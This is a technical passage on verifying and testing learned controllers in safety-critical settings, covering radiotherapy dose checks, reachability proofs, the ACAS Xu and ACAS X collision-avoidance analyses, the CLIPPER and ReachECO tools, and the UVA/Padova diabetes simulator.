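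These studies mostly concern language models, and the size of the effect may be different for a dosing rule or a driving controller. But the problem also occurs with tabular data, such as hospital records. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports positive correlations between the errors of all the model types it compares on the same tabular data. The errors of random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, were highly correlated. Training a different algorithm on the same data is therefore a weak way to make a check independent.

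### Recalculating the dose in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy has long used independent checks of computed treatments. Planning software calculates how much radiation the beams will deliver to the tumour and surrounding organs. *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* divides checks of individual plans into measurement and software calculation. Physicists measure by delivering the plan to a phantom, a block of plastic with radiation detectors. This tests the real treatment machine, but in plastic instead of the patient's body. They recalculate by running separate dose software on the patient's scan, which takes the body into account but does not test the machine.

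In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on 30 plans for head and neck cancer and 30 altered versions, with alterations that included errors in tissue density and in the description of the beam. Even with optimised alarm thresholds, neither method reliably detected all the errors. Optimised thresholds tend to make a check look better than it is, so both methods would probably perform worse in routine use.

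A high pass rate does not show that a check works. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* covers measurements of 13,003 plans for intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which the strength of each beam varies across its width. About 2.3% of the plans failed, a rate that stayed nearly constant over the years. A common test that compares measured and calculated dose across a whole plane detected few of the errors. The review concludes that a department in which no plan ever fails may be using an insensitive test.

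Physicists can also combine recalculation with the machine's log files. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* compares this approach with conventional measurement. The logs record how the machine moved during delivery, which recalculation alone does not cover. But they come from the machine under test, so if a position sensor is out of alignment, the delivery and the log may both be wrong.

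Recalculating the dose works the same way whether a person or a learned planner made the plan, because it starts from the beam settings. But it usually takes the outline of the tumour from the plan. If AI software has drawn that outline in the wrong place, both calculations can show the right dose for the outlined area while the beams miss part of the tumour. Checking the outline requires another source, such as a doctor who draws it without first seeing the AI version.

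### Learned world models as checkers

A rule that searches a learned world model for the best action tends to choose actions that the model mistakenly rates too highly. Suppose it compares 20 treatments that all carry a true risk of 5%, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will, on average, be only about 1.3%. A check that runs the same model will give the same 1.3%. For the chosen treatment, a second model with unrelated errors would give about 5% on average, and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's would give about 2%.

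Wang and colleagues argue that when a world model evaluates another system, the value of its evidence depends on how independent the model is of that system. They also warn that a model that uses the same representations and data to propose actions and to score them can fail at both tasks at once.

Pickard and colleagues tried to separate planning from evaluation in sepsis treatment. They trained a network on the records of 36,930 intensive care patients at eight hospitals to predict the next entry in a patient's record, such as a laboratory result or a drug. To choose a treatment, their program inserts a vasopressor, an antibiotic, a steroid or none of these into the record, has the network generate the next 24 hours, and picks the option with the best predicted outcome. In simulation, it repeats this daily. At first the same network planned the treatments and simulated the patients, and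 the planner did better than rules learned by trial and error, on both organ failure and predicted risk of death.

Pickard and colleagues then had the planner use an earlier version of the network, saved after 40% of its training, and scored the results with a later version. The planner still did better than the clinicians' policy. The researchers call the loss of performance modest and report that it was larger for the risk of death than for organ failure. They conclude that the planner was not merely exploiting a model it shared with the evaluation.

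The experiment shows that the planner was not relying only on quirks of one version of the network. But both versions have the same design and learned from the same records. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already likely to die, both versions can wrongly learn that the drug is dangerous, and more training will not correct this. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of confounding affects their data and can make predictions unreliable for treatments that are rare in the records.

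Another of their tests suggests that the problem is real. They inserted more and more doses of a drug into the records of very sick patients and had the network predict the risk of death. With steroids, the predicted risk fell from 38% after one inserted dose to 12% after twenty. The benefit of steroids is still disputed after dozens of trials, so an effect this large is hard to believe. With vasopressors, the predicted risk rose from 49% to 73% at ten doses and then fell to 52% at twenty. The rise could be because sicker patients receive more of these drugs. The network still predicted deaths in hospital very well on patients it had not seen, ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor 94% of the time. Such accuracy does not show that it can predict what a drug will do, which is a different task.

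When its goal was to reduce deaths, the planner recommended more steroids than the clinicians gave. Pickard and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with trials in which steroids probably reduced deaths. It may equally come from the network exaggerating the effect of steroids. Scoring the plans in a physiological simulator, or comparing the predicted effect of steroids with the effect measured in a trial, would be a stronger test than using a later version of the same network.

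### How a checking model earns trust

Developers have to test a checking model on data that neither it nor the rule has used. They can start by holding back the records of some patients from the same hospital, but clinicians there treated those patients according to the same habits, so the records are confounded in the same way. Results from another hospital are less affected by this confounding, and results from a trial are affected even less.

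The test should also focus on errors that change the verdict. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it alters which plans count as safe or how they rank. For an insulin pump with a lower glucose limit of 70 mg/dL, predicting 190 when the true value will be 180 rarely matters, but predicting 75 when it will be 65 would lead the check to approve a harmful dose. A model with a small average error can still be inaccurate in the narrow range near the limit, where errors change the verdict.

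How much evidence a model needs depends on how it will be used. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computational models of medical devices. Developers first state the question the model should help answer and its exact role in answering it, called the context of use. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, based on how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stricter the goals they set for checking the code, comparing predictions with measurements, and showing that those measurements are relevant to the intended use. If the evidence doesn't meet these goals, they can collect more, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

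For the insulin pump, the question might be whether the rule can raise a dose without a nurse's approval. The context of use could be limited to adults on a hospital ward, doses up to twice the standard one, and glucose over the next eight hours. If the model is the only safeguard, its influence is high, and so are the consequences of an error, because very low glucose can kill. Developers would then need to compare the model's predictions with the lowest glucose measured in each of a group of patients who had actually received raised doses. If a nurse reviews every increase, the model has less influence and weaker evidence may be enough. The model has not been validated for children or for doses three times the standard one, so the software should not approve the increase in those cases.

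The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on computational models in medical device submissions. It covers models based on physical or physiological mechanisms but not purely data-driven ones, so it would not apply to a learned world model like the one in EHR-MPC. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance with a seven-step version of the process for AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs.

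## Proving that a learned controller stays safe in the model

Once developers have a checking model, they can try to prove that a learned controller never reaches an unsafe state in it. Closed-loop reachability analysis does this by calculating with sets of states instead of single states, to cover every permitted starting state. "Closed-loop" means the calculation includes both the controller and the physical system.

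The reachable set at step $k$ contains every state that the system can be in after $k$ steps. Computing it exactly is usually impractical for a neural network, so programs compute a larger set $\hat X_k$ that certainly contains it, known as an over-approximation. They work in four steps:

1. Start with a set $\hat X_0$ that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs over that set.
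3. Apply the model's equations to every combination of state, output and disturbance within the bounds, and enclose the results in a new set $\hat X_1$.
4. Test whether $\hat X_1$ overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, return to step 2 with $\hat X_1$ as the starting set.

If none of the first $T$ sets overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe in the model for $T$ steps. If one of these sets also lies entirely inside the set at the step before, later steps add no new states, so the proof holds for any number of steps.

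*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the usual way to bound a network's outputs. Many networks consist of units that output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the program encloses the unit's output between two straight lines, for example 0 below and $0.75(z+1)$ above. These lines are easy to combine from layer to layer, which gives upper and lower bounds on the whole network that are linear in the state. The bounds are somewhat loose, since at $z=0$ the unit outputs 0 but the upper line allows anything up to 0.75.

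### One step by hand

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, the controller outputs $u=-x$, and the next state is $x+0.5u$. The state starts in $[1,2]$. Substituting $-x$ for $u$ gives a next state of $0.5x$, so its true range is $[0.5,1]$.

A program that bounds the controller separately finds only that $u$ lies between −2 and −1. If it then treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated, it calculates that the next state lies between $1+0.5(-2)=0$ and $2+0.5(-1)=1.5$, a range three times as wide as the true one. To reach 0, $x$ would have to be 1 while $u$ was −2, but the controller outputs −2 only when $x$ is 2.

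Now suppose the next state must be at least 0.3. The controller meets this requirement, but the program cannot prove it because the computed range includes values below 0.3. Either an unsafe controller or loose bounds can produce such values, so an inconclusive result does not show that a controller is unsafe.

The overestimate also grows with each step. Applying the same crude calculation to $[0,1.5]$ gives $[-0.75,1.5]$, while the true range after two steps is $[0.25,0.5]$. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 wide and the true range is about 0.001 wide.

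Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds. The half $[1.5,2]$ leads to $[0.5,1.25]$, which meets the requirement. The half $[1,1.5]$ leads to $[0.25,1]$, which still includes values below 0.3. Splitting that half again gives $[0.375,0.75]$ and $[0.5,0.875]$, which completes the proof. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, computes bounds for each piece, sets aside the pieces that pass, and splits the others. The program also tries individual points in the pieces that fail. If the requirement had been at least 0.6, trying $x=1$ would have given 0.5, a real violation, and no more splitting would have been needed.

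A program can also split on a unit inside the network. In the example above, the unit outputs exactly 0 when $z$ is between −1 and 0, and $z$ when $z$ is between 0 and 3, so the slack disappears in both cases. But the number of cases grows quickly with repeated splitting. Halving the range of every variable once turns a 12-dimensional box into 4,096 boxes.

Keeping track of how the output depends on the state often takes less computation. Suppose the program proves that $u$ is within 0.1 of $-x$. The next state is then within 0.05 of $0.5x$, which gives $[0.45,1.05]$ without any splitting.

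### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, issues turn commands. Its designers used a Markov decision process to compute the best advice for each situation in a huge grid, and stored the results in a lookup table. Researchers later proposed compressing the table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units.

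The system selects a network based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each second, the selected network takes in the distance between the aircraft, their angles and their speeds, and outputs one of five advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

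These networks became a standard test for verification methods, but most of the work concerned single outputs. For example, one property requires the system to order a turn whenever the other aircraft, known as the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. A turn in the wrong direction satisfies this property, and so does a turn that the system reverses a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks avoid collisions throughout an encounter. They made the task as easy as they could for the system by assuming that its sensors were perfect, its own aircraft began each turn instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Encounters began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. They counted an encounter as unsafe if it led to a near mid-air collision, meaning that the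 aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

The first step was to round the state to the nearest cell in a grid before the network received it. The cells initially measured 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Every situation in a cell then gets the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The system with this rounding is called the quantised system.

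They then searched backwards from the collisions. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and calculated exactly which states, one second earlier, would lead into each piece under a given turn. They kept only the cells from these in which the network actually orders that turn, and repeated the calculation. If no earlier states remain, the piece is unreachable. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a route from a permitted start to a collision.

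A collision in the quantised system may not occur in the original one, so Bak and Tran rerun each case from its starting state without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, their method makes the grid finer and searches again. They prove that this process ends either with a safety proof for the quantised system or with a real collision in the original.

It found collisions within about a minute, and the original networks produced them too. In one case, the two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (1,200 km/h). The system's own aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) and has already cleared the intruder's path. Given the published starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. Seven seconds into the run, the network commands a weak right turn. It keeps the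 aircraft turning right for nearly a minute, back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart.

Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems can hide this kind of failure. It compares the number of near collisions in many simulated encounters with and without the system, so a system that prevents most collisions scores well even if it causes a few new ones.

Another collision probably came from the way the inputs describe angles. Shortly before it, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. The intruder has hardly moved, but the network's input has jumped by 360 degrees. In a third case, the network issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is still too slow to avoid it. Fixing this might require a longer range as well as a better network.

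Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's own speed. Using a finer grid, they proved the quantised system safe for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original networks. Airliners normally cruise below the proven range, so the restriction would exclude most flights.

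The proof also does not apply to the original networks. For it to apply, an aircraft would have to round its inputs in flight in the same way, which Bak and Tran expect would reduce performance slightly. They also tested for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second could enter and leave the 500-foot zone between tests. Bak and Tran say existing methods could fix this by enlarging the sets to cover the time between tests.

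Random simulation would rarely have found some of these failures. When the aircraft started with vertical separation, simulations averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters.

### Checking the airliner tables against a proved model

The version of ACAS X for airliners gives pilots vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the situations in which each piece of advice is safe, proved those conditions correct, and then compared them with the system's lookup table. This let them check the table without following every possible flight forward.

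They used a hybrid model, which combines sudden changes, such as new advice, with continuous motion. Suppose an aircraft has vertical speed $v$ and the pilot must reach a climb rate $c$ with an acceleration of at least $a$. The height gained after $t$ seconds is at least

$$vt+\tfrac{a}{2}t^2 \quad\text{until the aircraft reaches } c, \text{ and then}\quad ct-\frac{(c-v)^2}{2a}.$$

The advice is safe if the aircraft is more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. For example, an aircraft in level flight, with an intruder ahead at the same altitude, is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches that rate. At that minimum acceleration, it needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If the two are approaching at 800 feet per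 second, the advice is safe only if they start at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, they must start another 4,000 feet apart. The model also allows for a pilot who moves the wrong way during the delay.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes the safety theorem in this compact form, where $L$ is the condition that the advice is safe:

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\mathit{advisory};\,?L \,\cup\, \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion})^*]\ \mathit{nocol}.$$

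The part in square brackets describes one round of the encounter, and the star allows any number of rounds. In each round, the system either issues new advice that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old advice, the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that an encounter that starts with safe advice never ends in a near collision. The theorem reduces a question about all future motion to an arithmetic test that a computer can repeat billions of times, using only the present situation.

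Jeannin and colleagues ran the test on 648,591,384,375 points in the table, assuming that pilots take three seconds to respond. At 15,160,434,734 of them (2.3%), the table's advice failed the test although other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7% combines points where the advice was safe with points where no available advice passed the test, for instance because the aircraft were already too close, so it is not a safety rate.

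Not all 15 billion failures lead to collisions. The model assumes that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. The team allowed for one later correction in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016). Between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots respond. Even these may include false alarms, because the conditions guarantee safety but are stricter than necessary in some situations.

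The comparison still found real faults. In one case an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which is descending at the same rate. Without advice, the two would pass each other's altitude well before they met. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the aircraft levels off and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of its altitude about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and began improving that part of the system. The proved model does not share this error because it calculates the meeting time directly from the equations of motion.

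The check covered only the stored points. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between these points, and advice that is not best at any neighbouring point can still rank best between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. Their model also assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed these assumptions by modelling the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved conditions under which the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is more agile in every way.

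The conditions do not depend on any particular table, so researchers can also apply them to neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) did so for networks that give vertical advice. Among other failures, it reports a network that advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then, in an unsafe situation, advises a descent at that rate.

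### What the tools could prove in September 2026

Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER, a verification program, in September 2026. It encloses the equations of motion between flat surfaces, as other programs enclose a network's units between straight lines, so it can calculate bounds for the controller and the physical system together and track how a later state depends on the starting state. When the bounds are too loose, it can split the starting set, the set at a later step, or the range of a unit in the network. It picks the split it estimates will tighten the bounds most.

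CLIPPER handled ten of 12 benchmark instances from AINNCS, the neural-network category of a 2025 verification competition. The instances have between 2 and 12 state variables. Of the five programs it was compared with, CORA handled eight instances, immrax seven, and the other three four each. Four of CLIPPER's ten had false specifications, so there was nothing to prove and it only computed the reachable sets. It certified six of the eight specifications that hold. The table lists those eight, with the computing time for CLIPPER and its closest competitor.

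| Task | State variables | Steps | Time covered in the model | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3 s | 3.5 s | not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
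| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 4 | 30 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 5 s | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 s | not proved | not proved |

None of the six programs solved the quadrotor or the docking task. Docking has only four variables, so the number of variables does not fully explain these failures. But its starting set is large, with each position coordinate anywhere between 70 and 106 metres.

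CLIPPER is slower than CORA on the tasks where a vehicle turns. It stores each reachable set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and a square turned 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area. CORA uses shapes with slanted sides, which fit more closely. But CORA failed on attitude control and on an aeroplane model with 12 variables, and CLIPPER handled both.

Most of the slack in these benchmarks came from the equations of motion, not the networks, so CLIPPER never split a unit in a network. The unicycle's controller has 500 units, and only seven could be either on or off in the first pass. Larger networks may behave differently. Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system that works from images, using an image generator in place of the camera. Earlier researchers had divided the system's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could neither prove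 safety nor find a crash in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided. The image experiments took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Any proof applies only to the generator's images, not to a real camera's.

All the results in the table are for discrete time. The benchmarks described continuous motion, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with steps of between 0.05 and 1 second, treating the rate of change as constant during each step. The proofs therefore cover the state at the end of each step, but not what happens in between. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, which can be enough to clip the corner of an obstacle. The proofs also cover only the listed time spans, which for cruise control is five seconds of driving.

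### Repairing a controller when the proof fails

When a proof fails, developers should first find out why. They can run the controller from the suspicious starting state, as Bak and Tran did. If it really reaches an unsafe state, the fault is in the controller. If it doesn't, tighter bounds or more splitting may complete the proof. They can also restrict the conditions of use, although for ACAS Xu this left only very fast aircraft.

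Changing the controller can be hard because the action just before the violation may not be the one to change. The car from the earlier examples brakes at up to 8 m/s² and approaches a wall at 20 m/s. Suppose its controller makes a decision every half-second and never brakes. It decides at 26, 16 and 6 metres from the wall, and then crashes. Braking at 16 or 6 metres would be too late, because the car needs 25 metres to stop. To prevent the crash, the controller has to brake at 26 metres, two decisions before its last one.

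ReachECO, which Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, introduced in November 2026, automates this search. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and take one fixed action in each. The program computes the reachable sets forward until it finds a box of states from which the controller's action may lead to harm. It then looks for another action that is safe for one step. If it finds none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, and so on. For two steps, starting from box $B_0$, the condition is

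$$\exists a_0:\ \text{safe}(B_0,a_0)\ \wedge\ \forall B_1\in \text{Succ}(B_0,a_0)\ \ \exists a_1:\ \text{safe}(B_1,a_1).$$

In words, box $B_0$ must have a safe first action $a_0$ that leads only to boxes that also have a safe action. The set $\text{Succ}(B_0,a_0)$ contains every box that $a_0$ can lead to from $B_0$.

ReachECO records regions from which it has established that harm is unavoidable, so that it doesn't search them again. It also has to combine the repairs, which may require different actions in the same cell, for example braking for one obstacle and steering for another. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If there is none, the program backtracks further. After each repair, it recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest step the change affects, because a repair can send the system into states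 it did not reach before.

If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe in the model for the period checked. Otherwise ReachECO returns "unknown", which may mean only that the bounds were too loose or the search too narrow. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks.

| Task | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a car at constant speed | 5 of 5, for unlimited time | 12.6% on average | 19 seconds on average |
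| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3, until docked | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car steering around two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

The cruise control figures are for runs in which the program was given only the rule that collisions are unsafe and could use only full braking as a repair. When it was also given the exact boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of cells. That boundary is easy to calculate for a braking car but not for most systems. The repairs also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the controllers for another 200,000 steps worked less well. None of them was safe in every test run afterwards, and some lost much of their reward.

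Kresse and colleagues trained the docking controllers themselves, so their result does not solve the competition task on which CLIPPER failed. It covers a larger starting region than the competition task, and more than 850 steps instead of 40. Before its 3,309 changes, one controller was safe in only 76% of sampled runs from that region, but the changes affected less than 0.001% of its cells. The cells make this kind of proof easier because the exact action in each one is known, so the program does not have to bound a network's outputs. Developers would have to convert or retrain an ordinary neural network first. All three tasks also have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge.

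Before the repair, the steering controller reached its goal safely in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the proof failed at the third step. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the 39 cells that ReachECO changed. The original actions in those cells may have been dangerous in rare cases, or they may have been harmless and the bounds too loose. Kresse and colleagues do not determine which, but starting runs in those cells or computing tighter bounds for them would help.

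## Testing a controller on simulated patients and simulated traffic

The verification programs described above handle models with up to about a dozen state variables. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* (Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues, 2022) uses an 18-variable model of type 1 diabetes. A realistic test of an insulin controller also needs meals, a noisy glucose sensor and a pump that sometimes fails. For systems like this, developers usually use simulation instead of proof. They run the controller in the model many times, with different patients or traffic situations, and count the runs that go wrong.

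### Setting up the tests

| Step | Insulin controller | Driving controller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Meal times and sizes, late or forgotten meal doses | Road layouts, speeds, weather |
| Choose a population | Virtual patients of different ages and insulin sensitivities | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians with different habits |
| Add faults | Sensor dropouts, a stuck pump | A dirty camera, weak brakes |
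| Set pass criteria | Limits on low glucose for every patient | No collisions, a minimum distance to pedestrians |
| Search for failures | Sensor errors and meals that together cause low glucose | Manoeuvres by other drivers that cause a crash |

Simulation is especially useful for tests that would be too dangerous to run on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* suggests simulating sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, lost communication and unannounced meals. Toffanin (2020) tested AndroidAPS, a free dosing app that people with diabetes set up themselves, with insulin sensitivity 30% above and below normal and with meal doses 50% too large or too small. In traffic simulations, it is hard to choose how other road users should behave. Cars replayed from recordings keep to their recorded paths even when the tested car has stopped in front of them, and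 models of drivers can be wrong.

Developers should set the pass criteria before the first run and apply them to each virtual patient. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* that average results can look acceptable even when vulnerable virtual patients have low glucose. Similarly, the average in the delivery-vehicle tests could look acceptable even if some missions broke the limit.

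The simulated scenario can also hide a controller's failures. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of AndroidAPS in which every virtual patient whose measured glucose falls below 65 mg/dL receives 16 grams of sugar, at most once every half-hour. A real patient may be asleep and not take the sugar. Because the sugar shortens the time spent at low glucose, a test that measures only that time would make the controller look better than it is. The test should also count how often patients receive the sugar, as Schmitzer and colleagues do.

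### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. In a closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009), by Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, describes a simulator that researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built to test such controllers. The simulator connects the controller to models of the body, sensor errors and the pump, including the delay before insulin delivered under the skin reaches the blood.

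The model of the body tracks the glucose in the blood, $G_p$, and in slower tissues such as muscle, $G_t$:

$$\dot G_p = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1G_p + k_2G_t$$

$$\dot G_t = -U_{id} + k_1G_p - k_2G_t$$

The liver adds glucose to the blood at rate $EGP$, and food adds it at rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys remove some ($E$) when the level is high. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe the exchange between blood and tissues. Insulin reduces $EGP$ and increases $U_{id}$, the rate at which tissues take up glucose. Other equations describe the stomach, the gut and insulin.

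The whole model has 26 free parameters, and a virtual subject is one set of values for them. The simulator has 300 subjects: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The adults' insulin needs range from 21 to 98 units a day. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such patients synthetic, because their parameters come from statistical distributions and not from measurements of one person.

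Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated sensor errors with data from 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. The real sensors read more than 30 mg/dL too high 1.8% of the time and the simulated ones 2.2%, and the rest of the distribution also matched well. The simulator makes each error depend on earlier ones, but the published comparison does not account for the order of the errors, so it does not test whether simulated errors last as long as real ones. Duration matters because an hour of high readings can lead to a large overdose, even though a single one does little harm.

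One test simulates a pump stuck at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. A very insulin-sensitive subject's glucose falls from 110 mg/dL to 70 in 37.5 minutes, while a subject with low sensitivity takes over two hours to reach 70. In 37.5 minutes the pump delivers about 94 units, twice what the average virtual adult needs in a day. Most of that insulin has yet to act, so an alarm at 70 mg/dL would come far too late.

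In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials, but not human trials, in testing closed-loop insulin controllers. In April it relied entirely on simulated tests when it allowed a human trial of a controller. Later papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", but Kovatchev and colleagues say this goes too far, because the FDA accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. They add that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people.

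### What the early versions left out

| Version | Main features | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Meals, insulin, sensor and pump models, 300 virtual subjects | One meal |
| 2013 | The hormone glucagon, stronger insulin action at low glucose, new virtual subjects | One meal |
| 2017 | Insulin sensitivity that changes during the day, the early-morning rise in glucose, new models of insulin absorption and sensor errors | One day |

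The 2008 version kept each subject's insulin sensitivity constant because researchers did not yet have the data to describe how it changes. In real patients, the same dose can have a much larger effect at some times of day than at others. Suppose one unit normally lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and a controller gives four units to bring a reading of 260 down to 100. If the patient is 30% more sensitive at that hour, the same dose brings it down to 52, a dangerously low level that a test on a virtual patient with constant sensitivity would miss.

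Another weakness of the virtual population was that the amount of variation between patients was largely assumed. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014) that the only reliable data on how the parameters vary came from adults without diabetes. The designers changed the averages to represent diabetes, and again for adolescents and children, but assumed that the spread was the same. The amount of variation matters most for the rare, unusually sensitive patient.

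The 2013 version removed virtual subjects with implausible physiology. One of its rules excluded the most unusual 5% of the parameter combinations the distribution produces. Some of the excluded combinations probably could not occur in a living person, but others may describe real patients, and a controller that fails only for those patients would pass every test.

Dalla Man and colleagues warn that simulations of several meals with the 2008 or 2013 version of the simulator are not realistic. Researchers have still run such simulations, including Schmitzer and colleagues, whose AndroidAPS test covers two days of meals in a commercial version based on the 2013 equations. One feature of the app estimates changes in the user's sensitivity from the past few hours and adjusts the doses. A test on a virtual patient whose sensitivity never changes can show whether this feature does harm, but not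 whether it works. Toffanin's 30% variations are a better test of the feature.

*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 version of the simulator, in which insulin sensitivity varies during the day and from person to person. Its simulated glucose varies over a day as it does in clinical data. Older versions remained in use. In 2022, Olçomendy and colleagues chose the commercial version because they did not want to alter a model that the FDA had accepted, and they acknowledged that this limited what they could conclude from their tests with several meals. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2017 version's rigid treatment of exercise and limited treatment of fat and protein. A controller tested only in this simulator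 could still be dangerous for someone who goes running after dinner.

### Simulated results and results in people

Some of the simulator's predictions have matched results in people. In simulations by Kovatchev and colleagues, a controller that reacts only to measured glucose gave too much insulin after meals, causing low glucose a few hours later. Clinical researchers had reported the same fault in patients. A controller that predicts glucose and knows about meals in advance mostly avoided it. A trial in 2008 and 2009 tested a predictive controller, designed using the 300 virtual subjects, on 20 adults. Episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 under the patients' usual control to 5, and the time in the overnight target range rose from 64% to 78%.

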